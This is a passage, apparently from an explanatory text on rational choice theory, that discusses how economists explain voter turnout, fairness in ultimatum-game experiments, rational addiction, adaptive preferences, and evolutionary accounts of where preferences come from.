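If she cares only about these amounts, she should stay at home. A higher chance of deciding the result would hardly change this. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) puts the chance at no more than about one in 12,500 for a US presidential election, and at that chance her expected benefit would be 80p.

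(If nobody else voted, Jill's vote would settle the election, so it can't be an equilibrium for everyone to stay at home. But for people in her position to be willing to vote, so few others would have to turn out that each vote had a one-in-2,000 chance of being decisive.)

Since millions of people do vote, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term to the formula in 1968. They thought it bizarre that a theory meant to explain political behaviour should class the fundamental political act as irrational. Their extra term, $D$, stands for what a citizen gets from the act of voting itself, such as the satisfaction of having done her duty. She now votes if

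$$pB + D \geq C,$$

so Jill votes if her sense of duty is worth at least £4.99 to her.

If our only evidence of her sense of duty is that she voted, her sense of duty doesn't explain why she voted. "Her $D$ is at least 4.99" is just another way of writing "she voted", and we could explain why her neighbour stayed home by giving him a smaller $D$. To avoid this, Downs counted behaviour as rational only if it served the goals that the theorist had postulated for that area of life, so he couldn't use non-political satisfactions to explain voting. Riker and Ordeshook knew that their broader definition was close to a tautology, but they thought it worse for a theorist to decide which goals are rational.

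Ordeshook later complained of a double standard, because nobody accuses us of making rationality a tautology when we say that a man went into a restaurant because he was hungry. He has a point, but we can check whether the man is hungry without watching him go in. We can ask when he last ate and predict that he will leave if the kitchen is closed.

We can sometimes check for a sense of duty in the same way. Riker and Ordeshook used national surveys in which University of Michigan researchers had asked four questions about a citizen's duty to vote. The answers are imperfect evidence. The Michigan researchers later dropped the questions, partly because they suspected that some people agree with whatever statement they hear. Still, *Turnout (2)*, a set of university course notes, reports that people who say they have a duty to vote are more likely to vote and less easily put off by small inconveniences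 such as bad weather.

The finding about the weather is the more useful one. Suppose Jill's sense of duty is worth £12 to her and her neighbour's is worth £5.50 to him. Both vote on a dry day, when voting costs £5. If rain raises the cost to £8, only Jill votes. Nobody could have predicted this from their turnout on the dry day, but someone who had asked them about duty beforehand could have. That prediction could have failed, so the duty term isn't empty in this form. It may still be the wrong explanation, since people who vote out of habit may come to say they believe in a duty. To find out, we would need to change people's sense of duty without changing the cost or the stakes, and see whether turnout changes too.

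Duty also doesn't explain why turnout tends to be higher when people expect a close result. If Jill's chance of deciding the election rises tenfold, $pB$ rises only from 1p to 10p, which would bring out only people who were within 9p of voting. Perhaps turnout rises because voters hugely overestimate their influence, or because parties campaign harder in close races.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, assume that voters have a different goal, improving the well-being of others. Suppose Jill thinks her party's victory would be worth £100 to each of ten million people, and she values a pound for a stranger as much as a penny for herself. The victory is then worth £10 million to her, and a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about is worth £10, more than the cost of voting. If the race becomes so one-sided that her chance falls to a tenth of that, voting is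 worth only £1 and she stays at home. In this example, concern for others can explain why closeness matters, which duty can't. Either goal would explain why Jill voted, but they lead to different predictions about whether she will vote again if the next race is one-sided.

### Green and Shapiro's charge

In their 1994 book, Green and Shapiro examined voter turnout, collective action, legislatures and electoral competition in the United States. Johnson reports that they accused rational choice theorists of changing their assumptions about people's goals, information or attitudes to risk until a model fitted the data, testing models badly, and abandoning a subject without explanation when a model failed. They could not see what behaviour, even in principle, would count against every version of the theory. They wanted theorists to name a credible rival explanation in advance and say what would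 count in its favour.

Johnson conceded that this was partly true, because theorists had worked much harder on their models than on testing them. He also agreed that the thin concept alone is "nearly useless for empirical research", which is why theorists have to add goals to it. But he argued that when a model fails, they should assume that they have misdescribed the situation, revise the model, and keep the assumption of rationality. One failure doesn't refute a research tradition, which we can judge only against a rival. He thought Green and Shapiro had none to offer, since explanations from norms or culture were too poorly developed to supply the precise alternatives they asked for.

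*Voting and Causal Responsibility* similarly argues that theorists should presume that voters and abstainers are both rational, and then ask which beliefs and desires make them act differently.

Johnson is right that scientists normally revise a model when it fails, but we also need a way to tell good revisions from bad ones, and his article shows how easy it is to make a bad one. Green and a colleague had found that self-interest had almost no effect on white Americans' opinions about court-ordered busing to desegregate schools, though it did affect who joined protests against it. Johnson suggested that giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort, that people might gain a reputation by telling their friends what they had said, and that they might see busing as a sign of further government intrusion. He called this only a sketch. Each suggestion is plausible, but he had no evidence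 for any of them apart from the behaviour they were meant to explain. A theorist could make them testable by predicting, for example, that opposition would weaken if respondents knew that the government planned no other intrusions.

He has a stronger argument about where the theory applies. Green and Shapiro wanted theorists to accept that self-interest explains only part of politics. Saying which part would require a theory of when people act from self-interest and when from norms or habit, and that theory would be about as general as the ones Green and Shapiro distrusted. Still, a model that predicts almost no turnout is wrong whether or not anyone has a better one.

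According to Damiani's *Looking for a Science of Politics* (2026), many political scientists thought this debate had ended hopes of extending rational choice theory across their discipline. Enthusiasm has declined since about 2000, and economists have absorbed much of the formal work under the name of political economy. Damiani also shows that Riker had lost confidence in prediction long before. In the 1970s, the political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield had proved that when politics involves several issues at once, majority preferences almost always form cycles, like those of Jill's household. Even a theorist who knew what every voter wanted might be unable to predict the result, because it would depend on who framed the questions and the order in which they were put to a vote. So a thick model can also fail by predicting nothing definite.

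### Turning down free money

Bargaining experiments are a cleaner test than elections, because the experimenter controls the stakes. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, both players get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's offer. If both players want only money and know this about each other, the responder will accept a penny, so the proposer will offer almost nothing.

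Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, ran the game with £20 at Royal Holloway and analysed the choices of 61 people, who each played both roles. The average offer was 40 per cent of the money, the same average that an earlier review of many such experiments found. About 48 per cent of people offered an equal split, and only 11 per cent made the offer the selfish model predicts, nothing or £1.

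Some of the generous proposers may not have been fair-minded. So many responders turned down low offers that a completely selfish proposer would have done best by offering half. Offers of £6 to £9 would have earned the proposer £9 to £9.60 on average, compared with £10 for an equal split. The refusals are harder to reconcile with selfishness, because anyone who turned down £5 chose to get nothing rather than £5.

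This refutes a thick assumption but not the thin one, because a person can consistently prefer nothing for both players to £5 for herself and £15 for a stranger. Blanco and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which James Andreoni and John Miller gave people money to share with a stranger and varied how much it cost to give. Most people's choices satisfied the revealed preference axioms, so their generosity fitted a utility function that included the stranger's money. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from a large body of research that only a minority of people are purely selfish.

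### A formula for fairness

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for such preferences. If I get $x$ and you get $y$, my utility is

$$u = \begin{cases} x - \alpha(y - x) & \text{if I have less than you,} \\ x - \beta(x - y) & \text{if I have more.} \end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how much I dislike being behind, and $\beta$ how much I dislike being ahead. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the sum is £10, and the proposer offers me $s$. If I accept, I will be behind by $10 - 2s$, so my utility is

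$$s - 0.5(10 - 2s) = 2s - 5.$$

If I refuse, we both get nothing and my utility is 0, so I will refuse any offer below £2.50. This value of $\alpha$ is close to the average of 0.467 for being behind that Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) calculated in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, using 289 estimates from 40 articles. Their average for being ahead was 0.331.

An economist can take a middle way between thin and thick models by assuming the form of a preference, inferring its parameters from choices in one game, and using them to predict choices in another. Her model is false only if the predictions fail, and it is not empty as long as she cannot adjust the parameters freely for each game.

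One prediction of Fehr and Schmidt's formula holds however much the proposers dislike inequality. If several proposers compete to make an offer to a single responder, who can accept only the highest, the responder will get all the money. When the best offer so far is £8 out of £10, a proposer who refuses to beat it will get nothing while the responder gets £8. If he offers £8.10 instead, he gets £1.90 and is less far behind the responder. His dislike of inequality gives him no reason to stop, so the offers rise to £10. Alvin Roth and colleagues had found in 1991 that responders in four countries got nearly everything in this game, although offers in the ordinary ultimatum game were fairly equal.

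### The dispute over the numbers

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this research as a case study in their call for stricter standards among experimenters. They complained that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters" to fit new data. Fehr and Schmidt had originally divided people into four types, but in three later papers on contracts and property rights, which they call the contract papers, they used only two:

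| | Original types | Types in the contract papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$) | 30% | 60% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 30% | – |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.6$ | 30% | – |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0.6$ | – | 40% |
| $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 0.6$ | 10% | – |

In *On the explanatory value of inequity aversion theory*, Shaked argued that the theory explains nothing because it has infinitely many parameters and so can predict anything from fierce competition to full cooperation.

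Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had used the same two types in all three contract papers, and had used two rather than four only because the games were very tedious to solve with four. They said they had never claimed that the ultimatum game uniquely determined the original figures, and had not intended the contract experiments as tests of the theory. Binmore and Shaked thought it likely that people bring various social norms into the laboratory, and that the way an experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt objected that this explanation was itself empty, because without a list of norms or a theory of what triggers each, it could explain any result after the event.

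Fehr and Schmidt are right that simplification needn't be cheating, but their simplified numbers in the contract papers no longer fit the experiments they had started from. If 60 per cent of people were selfish, 60 per cent of responders would accept any positive offer, twice as many as the original figures imply.

Shaked's charge holds for some games but not others. With competing proposers, the prediction is the same whatever numbers are chosen to describe the players' preferences. But in a game where people contribute to a common fund and can then punish those who gave little, Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that if enough players are willing to punish, any level of contribution from nothing to everything can be an equilibrium. In that case, the contributions we observe are weak evidence for or against the theory.

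The contract experiments also gave mixed results. In one, employers chose between a contract with a generous wage in advance and one with a voluntary bonus afterwards. The two-type model predicted that all employers would choose the bonus contract, and 88 per cent did. It predicted average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 5.2. But it predicted an average bonus of 6.2, and employers paid 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt argue that they still learned from the model that bonus contracts do better whatever the mixture of fair and selfish people.

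Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended the theory, citing many experiments as evidence that people dislike inequality. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. They agreed that social preferences are real, but pointed out that people change with practice. In one-shot games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, somewhat fewer than half of beginners play selfishly, but after about ten rounds roughly 90 per cent do.

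### The same people in several games

If the formula describes what individuals want, someone who dislikes inequality in one game should dislike it in another. Blanco and colleagues tested this. To measure $\beta$, they asked each person to choose between keeping all of £20, with nothing for a stranger, and various equal amounts for both. Someone who is indifferent between this and £8 each would give up £12 to remove a gap of £20, so her $\beta$ is 12/20, or 0.6. This number has consequences elsewhere:

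- In the ultimatum game, each extra pound that a proposer offers costs him £1 and narrows the gap by £2. If his $\beta$ is above 0.5, he should offer half.
- In another game, two people could put money into a shared fund that paid each of them 70p for every pound. A pound costs the giver 30p and gives the other person 70p, which changes the gap by £1. If the giver's $\beta$ is below 0.3, he should contribute nothing.

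The table gives the number of people who should have acted in each way, the number who did, and the number who belonged to both groups:

| | Should have | Did | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer an equal split | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| Contribute nothing to the fund | 20 | 17 | 7 |

The formula predicts the totals fairly well, but not which people make them up. If $\beta$ had nothing to do with behaviour in these games, we would expect about 16 people to be in both groups in the first row and 6 in the second. A test that compared only totals, as most earlier tests did, would have counted both results as successes. Blanco and colleagues suspect that the formula picks up different motives in different games. The numbers it assigns to a person are therefore of little use for predicting what that person will do next, although they may describe how people behave in aggregate.

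### Predictions and mechanisms

Fehr and Schmidt say that a model can be useful even if it is wrong about most individuals. The best-known version of this defence is in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method in economics, which argues that we should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, and that its assumptions needn't be realistic. For example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he works out the angles with complicated formulas, although he may know no mathematics.

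Friedman's argument doesn't defend the model in which Jill votes only for her £10,000, or the one in which responders accept a penny, because their predictions are false as well as their assumptions. It does defend the selfish model of competing proposers, which correctly predicts that the responder gets nearly everything. But we couldn't learn from it that assuming selfishness would work there and fail with a single proposer. To know that, an economist needed Fehr and Schmidt's more realistic assumption that some people care about fairness. A fair-minded proposer can make the outcome fairer when he is alone, but not when others will outbid him.

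In a 2003 article, Paul MacDonald argued that the choice between thin and thick preferences depends on what a scholar wants from a theory. Thick preferences suit scholars who want general predictions and don't mind whether the assumptions are true, because if everyone has the same known goal, they can work out what anyone will do. Thin preferences suit scholars who want to identify the mechanisms that actually produce behaviour, because such preferences leave room for whatever the people being studied want.

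Turnout fits this only in part. The assumption that voters want material gain is thick and yields a very general prediction, but the prediction is so wrong that a scholar who cares only about prediction has no reason to keep it. A scholar looking for the mechanism can start from thin preferences, but she then has to find out whether Jill votes from duty or from concern for others. Adding the answer to her model makes it thick, but the goal in it is based on evidence rather than assumed.

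Bargaining fits MacDonald's claim better. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can be used to forecast the average offer, but explaining why a particular woman turned down £5 takes more than the formula. Still, prediction and explanation are hard to separate. Anyone using the formula to predict behaviour under a new kind of contract assumes that people's motives will stay the same, and Blanco and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that.

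*Pluralism about rationality in economics* (DesRoches and Wells, 2019) begins with a remark by Satz and Ferejohn, who thought it a mistake to interpret rational choice theory in only one way. On their view, the best interpretation depends on the question and on the circumstances in which people act, so the scholar's philosophy of science doesn't settle it. Roth's experiments show why circumstances matter. An economist could ignore the proposers' sense of fairness when they were competing, but when each proposer faced a responder alone, the economist needed to know which offers the responder would refuse as too small.

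## Whether rational choice can explain its own preferences

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the number $\alpha$ measures how much a person dislikes having less than someone else. An economist can estimate Jill's $\alpha$ from the offers she refuses, or assume a value for it, but neither tells the economist why Jill dislikes being behind. Critics have turned this into a general charge against rational choice theory:

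- Someone who infers a preference from choices reports a ranking that fits them.
- Someone who posits a preference stipulates a ranking.
- Neither explains why the person has that ranking and not another.
- Rational choice theorists have no other way of getting preferences.
- So rational choice theory can't explain where preferences come from.

The fourth premise is false of some preferences. We can derive Jill's preference for taking an umbrella from her wish to stay dry and the forecast she heard, just as Frieden derived a firm's preference for quotas from its wish for profit. The charge concerns basic preferences, such as the wish to stay dry, that aren't derived from others in this way. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, complain that the standard theory treats these as "an essential but inexplicable feature of the agent's personal identity". Economists call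 preferences exogenous if a model takes them as given, and endogenous if the model explains them.

Leaving the origin of tastes to psychologists can lead economists to make wrong predictions. Suppose that a tax on bread makes people eat more rice, and that after ten years they prefer it. An economist who holds preferences fixed will wrongly predict that they will go back to bread when the government repeals the tax. Several economists and philosophers have therefore tried to explain basic preferences too, or what look like changes in them, within rational choice theory.

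### Tastes that never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) make the boldest attempt to explain preferences, by denying that there is much to explain. The Latin proverb means that there is no arguing about tastes, and people usually take this to mean that tastes are a private matter. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They think that if two people behave differently, or one person's behaviour changes, an economist should look for a difference in prices or incomes instead of concluding that tastes differ.

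The claim that tastes don't change sounds plainly false of music, since people who hear a lot of it often come to want more. Stigler and Becker reply that people ultimately want what they produce with the things they buy and the time they spend, and that the utility function ranks these products. A listener combines her time and skill to produce music appreciation. Her skill grows with her education and with the music she has already appreciated, so each hour of listening produces more appreciation.

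Suppose that an hour of Jill's time is worth £12, and that $M$ units of appreciation a week are worth $24\sqrt{M}$ pounds to her. As a beginner she gets one unit from an hour's listening, so she chooses the number of hours $t$ that maximises

$$24\sqrt{t} - 12t,$$

which is one hour. Some years later she gets two units from an hour. She now maximises

$$24\sqrt{2t} - 12t,$$

and listens for two hours.

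| | Beginner | Experienced listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a unit of appreciation | £12 | £6 |
| Hours a week | 1 | 2 |
| Units of appreciation a week | 1 | 4 |

Anyone who watched her would say that she had acquired a taste for music, but the formula for what appreciation is worth to her has not changed. Only the price has, and it is a price that no shop charges. (Jill should also count the value of the skill that each hour adds for later. This makes music cheaper for her than the table suggests, especially when she is young and has many years left to use the skill.)

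She wouldn't necessarily spend more time on music. If the lower price made her want only a unit and a half, she would need 45 minutes instead of an hour. Stigler and Becker conclude that the time people spend on music is more likely to grow with exposure if their demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price.

They apply the same reasoning in reverse to heroin. Past use reduces the euphoria a user gets from each dose, so euphoria becomes more expensive and she consumes less of it. But if she is unwilling to cut back much, she needs more heroin to get even this smaller amount. Suppose a dose used to give her two units of euphoria and now gives one. If she used to want two units a day and now settles for one and a half, her use rises from one dose to one and a half.

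Advertising is a harder case, because the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its central function is to create desires. On Stigler and Becker's account, an advertisement for jewellery makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that wearing it will bring them more prestige. They then buy more jewellery because they think prestige has become cheaper to get, though they want prestige no more than before.

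We can't observe units of appreciation, euphoria or prestige, so an economist can nearly always find a change in some hidden price to account for a change in behaviour. Stigler and Becker think their approach is still more disciplined than explaining behaviour by changes in taste, because people must buy less of something as its price rises, whereas tastes can change in any direction. This constrains them only if we can find out which way the hidden price moved. We may be able to do that for music, by giving lessons to some people and not to others, testing how much each group hears in a piece, and seeing whether those who learnt more listen more. For prestige, I can't think of a test that doesn't rely on what people buy.

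Even if this account works, it explains changes in behaviour and differences between people, but not the tastes they share. Jill's formula gives music a value from the start, and the theory doesn't explain why. Stigler and Becker end by saying that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, but geologists can explain the mountains, so the comparison doesn't seem to rule out an explanation of tastes.

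### Addiction as a plan

Becker went on to apply the approach to the people who seem to fit it least. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts have stable preferences and look ahead. In their model, a smoker's utility at any moment is

$$u(y, c, S),$$

where $c$ is how much she smokes now, $y$ is her consumption of everything else, and $S$ is a stock left behind by her past smoking. The stock grows as she smokes and wears off at a rate $\delta$, so that in the simplest case it changes at the rate $c - \delta S$.

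A larger stock makes her want the next cigarette more, but it also makes smoking more harmful to her future health and earnings. Since she looks ahead, she adds this future harm to the price of the packet. She is potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later, which happens when the increase in desire outweighs the increase in future harm. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

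The model can also explain why two people with the same utility function, wealth and prices end up differently. If stress makes Jill smoke heavily for a year, she may build up such a large stock that she keeps smoking after the stress ends, whereas her calmer twin never starts. Becker and Murphy mention soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most quit after coming home, but many did not. To avoid implying that all teenagers who have never smoked are equally at risk, they let some life events add to the stock directly, as if the person had already smoked. That makes the model more realistic, but part of the explanation then comes from outside the model.

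Its most distinctive prediction is that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more in the future. Suppose that Jill smokes $c_1$ cigarettes a day this year and $c_2$ next year, and that her best plan at current prices satisfies

$$c_1 = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_2 \quad \text{and} \quad c_2 = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_1.$$

The second equation says that the more she smokes this year, the more she will want to smoke next year. The first holds because a habit is less of a burden to someone who expects to go on feeding it. Solving them gives ten a day in both years. Now the government announces a tax for next year, which would reduce her smoking then by 1.5 a day whatever her habit, so that $c_2 = 3.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_1$. Compare her with a smoker who also smokes ten a day but never thinks ahead:

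| | This year | Next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement, both smokers | 10 | 10 |
| Jill, after the announcement | 9 | 8 |
| The smoker who doesn't look ahead | 10 | 8.5 |

Jill cuts down before the tax arrives, because there is less point in keeping up a habit that is about to become expensive.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this and found that people smoked more when past or future prices were lower. A permanent price change had almost twice as much effect in the long run as in the short run. In an earlier version of the paper, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimated that a 10 per cent price rise lasting a single period would reduce smoking by 3 per cent in that period, 1.5 per cent in the next, and about 0.7 per cent in the period before the rise.

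If addicts plan ahead, consumption this year should rise and fall with consumption last year and next year, after allowing for price. The usual test checks for this pattern. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to Canadian data on cigarettes, milk, eggs and oranges. Milk fit the pattern, and even came out as more addictive than cigarettes.

This is probably because milk drinking changes slowly. If a country drinks nearly as much milk each year as the year before, then last year's figure and next year's both predict this year's well, even though nobody is planning years ahead how much milk to drink. Auld and Grootendorst simulated data in which consumption drifted in this way and found that the test was likely to detect rational addiction where there was none. They concluded that researchers often can't use yearly totals of this kind to distinguish rational addiction from slow change.

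In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2020) reanalysed the same Canadian data using next year's price in the equation instead of next year's consumption. Only cigarettes passed the test for looking ahead. Canadians smoked less in years before a price rise, whereas next year's price made no statistically significant difference to how much milk they drank or how many eggs and oranges they ate. This makes the test usable again but weaker, because Dragone and Raggi would also have counted smoking more before a price rise, perhaps to stock up, as looking ahead.

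Better evidence comes from tax rises that a legislature has passed but that have not yet taken effect, because smokers can know about them in advance. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, considered earlier support for the theory very fragile, but found that monthly cigarette consumption in American states did fall after such rises were announced.

So smokers seem to look ahead, but this doesn't show that they are following a single consistent plan, as Becker and Murphy suppose they are. Gruber and Köszegi also considered smokers who give the present extra weight each time they choose, so they keep putting off quitting and would like someone to stop them. These smokers would also react to an announced tax, and Dragone and Raggi report that no sharp test on consumption data separates them from smokers with a consistent plan.

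### The fox's change of mind

Stigler and Becker explain away changes in taste. Elster thought that tastes do change and that how they change matters. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is possible. His example was the fox in *Sour Grapes*, who stopped wanting the grapes once he couldn't reach them.

A second fox, by contrast, eats a grape and finds that he doesn't like grapes. Both foxes prefer grapes to berries at first and berries to grapes afterwards, and their rankings are complete and transitive at both times. If we require only consistency, we can't tell the fox who fooled himself from the fox who learnt something.

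Watching the foxes for longer may not help us tell them apart. If the first fox despises the grapes only while they are out of reach, he will take them whenever he can, and his contempt will never show up in his choices. If he goes on despising them after someone lowers the branch, he will walk past them, just as the second fox does. Yet the difference matters to anyone who judges policies by whether people get what they prefer, because a government could satisfy the first fox by building a higher fence, so that he no longer wants the grapes.

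Mongin's general conclusion is that the thin theory can describe each period separately, with one ranking before the change and another after it, but can't analyse the change itself. Elster needed his broad theory for that, because it assesses whether desires are themselves rational. He separated preferences that form without the person's awareness, like the first fox's, from those a person deliberately cultivates because of a preference about which preferences to have. Stoics and Buddhists do the latter when they train themselves to be content with what they have.

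Elster hoped that this difference would leave visible traces. He suggested that people who adapt without meaning to tend to think less of what they can't have, whereas people who plan their own characters tend to think more of what they can. Mongin points out that this is hard to express in terms of utility. Start with 2 for grapes and 1 for berries:

| | Grapes | Berries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking less of the grapes | 0 | 1 |
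| Thinking more of the berries | 2 | 3 |

Since utility numbers show only an order, both rows describe the same ranking, with berries above grapes. To tell the rows apart, we would need a fixed zero, which ordinary utility theory doesn't have.

Elster also conjectured that unplanned changes in preferences tend to go too far and deliberate ones don't. Mongin regrets that nobody had tested this, and notes that real cases are often mixed. A soldier who asks to go to the front may be leaving himself no choice but to fight, and may also hope that battle will make him braver. If he then becomes indifferent to danger, we can't count this for or against the conjecture.

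Mongin also doubts Elster's notion of autonomy, the quality that the first fox's new preference lacks. One of Elster's signs of autonomy is that a person still wants something she can't have, which suggests that she hasn't adapted her wishes to her circumstances. Another, which he proposed tentatively, is that a change in what is possible shouldn't reverse her ranking of two options. These signs conflict in Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution. Once people could imagine a fairer industrial society, they came to think worse of the one they had, and ranked it below the old rural life they had formerly ranked lower. They wanted something out of reach, which is the first sign of autonomy, but they also reversed a ranking, which the second rules out.

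Mongin finds Elster's classification illuminating, but he objects that Elster doesn't always make clear what should replace the thin theory when it is no longer enough. I think this is fair. Elster showed that two people with the same preferences can have acquired them in importantly different ways, but he didn't provide a model of how they acquired them.

### Preferences built from reasons

Dietrich and List do provide one. They start from the idea that a person ranks options by their properties, and that only some properties move her at any given time. Someone who has had gallstones, for example, may begin to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich. The properties that move her make up her motivational state, $M$. She also has a ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call her weighing relation. In state $M$, she finds $x$ at least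 as good as $y$ exactly when

$$\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\},$$

where $\geq$ is the weighing relation. In words, she lists the properties of each option that currently move her, and compares the lists.

In their example a person chooses among four cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. She ranks being both sweet and healthy above being only healthy, being only healthy above being only sweet, and being only sweet above being neither. From this one ranking, we can work out how she ranks the cakes in every state:

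| What moves her | Her ranking of the cakes |
| --- | --- |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie, above the other two |
| Health | The two healthy cakes tie, above the other two |
| Neither | All four tie |

If she stops thinking about her health, her preference between the plain healthy cake and the sweet unhealthy one reverses, although she has learnt nothing new about either cake and her weighing relation has not changed.

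Dietrich and List show that this structure follows from two modest conditions. First, she must be indifferent between options that do not differ in any property that moves her. Second, if a new property begins to move her, her ranking of any two options that both lack it must stay the same. Suppose that whenever two motivational states are possible for her, the state containing only the properties they have in common is possible too. Then the two conditions hold exactly when a single weighing relation generates all her rankings.

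Dietrich and List think that economists can't, in general, explain the same changes as learning while holding preferences fixed. Information rules out possibilities permanently, so it can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth. In their example, a man struggling with alcohol already knows all about wine, but he stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once he is inside, the attractions of wine will move him and reverse his preference. Becker and Murphy's addict would have no such reason to avoid the bar, because she expects to still prefer her own plan wherever she is.

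The model also lets us describe the difference between the two foxes. The second fox has changed his belief about whether the grapes taste pleasant. We might say that the first is no longer moved by their sweetness. This locates the difference correctly, but we would still need evidence of what moves him, because his ranking of grapes and berries doesn't show it.

One objection is that we could explain any behaviour by saying that a new property had begun to matter. Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once we add a hypothesis about which states are possible, which circumstances bring them about, or how the person weighs properties. For instance, if no more than three properties can move her at once, she can sort options into at most eight levels, because there are only eight ways of having or lacking three properties. A ninth level would refute the hypothesis. To predict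 how a particular person's preferences will change, though, we need to know which circumstances trigger which state, and Dietrich and List leave that to psychology.

### Explanations that start from a preference

They also point out that we can treat the weighing relation as a preference in its own right, over options as the person perceives them. Her preferences among cakes then depend on a deeper preference that stays fixed, and we can ask where she got that one. This suggests a stronger version of the original charge:

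- When rational choice theorists explain a preference, they derive it from another ranking, together with facts about the person's beliefs or circumstances.
- Either they derive that ranking from a further one, or they take it as given.
- If they derive it, the same question arises about the further one.
- So the explanation either never ends or ends with a ranking that the theory doesn't explain.

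I think this argument is sound. Jill's listening depends on the value she puts on music appreciation, and the smoker's habit depends on a utility function in which past smoking raises her desire to smoke. Someone who deliberately cultivates a preference, like Elster's Stoic, does so because she already prefers to be a certain type of person.

The usual reply is that every explanation takes something as given. In a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a defender of rational choice wrote that he knew of no scientific theory that doesn't assume at least a few things that other scholars think need explaining. But he also distinguished between modelling preferences that vary over time and explaining why they vary, and agreed that rational choice isn't the best tool for explaining why. He considered it a shortcoming, though not a damning one, if a model shows how behaviour will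 change when some quantity shifts but not when or why that quantity will shift.

The reply shows that an explanation isn't at fault for stopping somewhere, but some stopping points are better than others. An explanation achieves something if what it takes as given is simpler or more stable than what it explains, and can be checked separately. Dietrich and List's model does well on simplicity. One weighing relation gives four rankings of cakes, and if ten properties could move a person in any combination, it would give a ranking for each of 1,024 motivational states. Stigler and Becker's account is even simpler, with one set of tastes for everybody, but it relies on hidden prices that are often impossible to check. "Jill votes because she prefers voting" takes as given what it was supposed to explain.

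The basic rankings may still have an explanation, since the regress shows only that the explanation can't be another preference. If Jill likes sweet things because of how her taste buds work, or because of what her parents fed her, we have explained a preference without saying that anybody preferred to have it. An economist can use that explanation and keep the rest of her model, as long as the taxes she is studying don't also change what parents feed their children.

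## Explaining preferences by evolution, upbringing and institutions

Social scientists have built models in which evolution or upbringing determines what people want. The modeller derives these preferences but still has to start from other assumptions.

### Preferences that pay

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what Güth later called the indirect evolutionary approach. People choose according to their preferences, but their material success determines whether those preferences spread, either because successful people have more children or because others copy them. A preference for something other than success can therefore spread if having it brings success.

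Suppose that the proposer in an ultimatum game over £10 can offer either £5 or £2. Proposers want only money. Some responders also want only money, but others are proud and would rather get nothing than accept £2. If proposers can tell who is proud, they offer the proud £5 and everyone else £2. Pride then spreads because proud responders earn more.

If proposers can't tell which responders are proud, offering £2 earns them £$8(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the share of responders who are proud, and offering £5 earns them £5. They therefore offer £2 as long as $p$ is below 3/8.

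| | Proud responder gets | Selfish responder gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposers can tell who is proud | £5 | £2 |
| They can't tell, and fewer than 3/8 are proud | nothing | £2 |
| They can't tell, and more than 3/8 are proud | £5 | £5 |

In the last case the two types do equally well. But if proposers occasionally offer £2 by mistake, the proud lose a little each time, and their share shrinks until it falls below 3/8, after which pride dies out.

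The modeller here assumes the game, the two types of responder and the selfish proposers, and derives which type survives. She does not infer preferences from anyone's choices, although she could compare her result with what responders do in experiments. She also assumes that money measures success, and this assumption matters as much as the assumed goal does in a thick model. If people copied whoever had the most friends, a different preference might spread.

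### Whether others can see a preference

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that which behaviour can last depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. In their model any preference may appear, and people meet at random in pairs to play a game. If they can see each other's preferences, behaviour can last only if it is efficient, meaning that the two players couldn't both earn more by jointly adopting another way of playing. If they can't, behaviour can last only if it is an equilibrium for players who care only about material success. In that case, any equilibrium in which a player would lose by deviating alone is stable, even if it is inefficient.

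Dekel and his colleagues also found that a tiny chance of seeing the other person's preferences can upset a wasteful equilibrium. Suppose that when two people meet, each can pay £1 to do the other a favour worth £4. Selfish people do no favours. A few newcomers then arrive who don't mind whether they do favours, and who do them only when they recognise another newcomer. Each time one newcomer recognises another, the pair gains £3, so newcomers do slightly better than the selfish and spread, even if recognition happens in only one meeting in a thousand.

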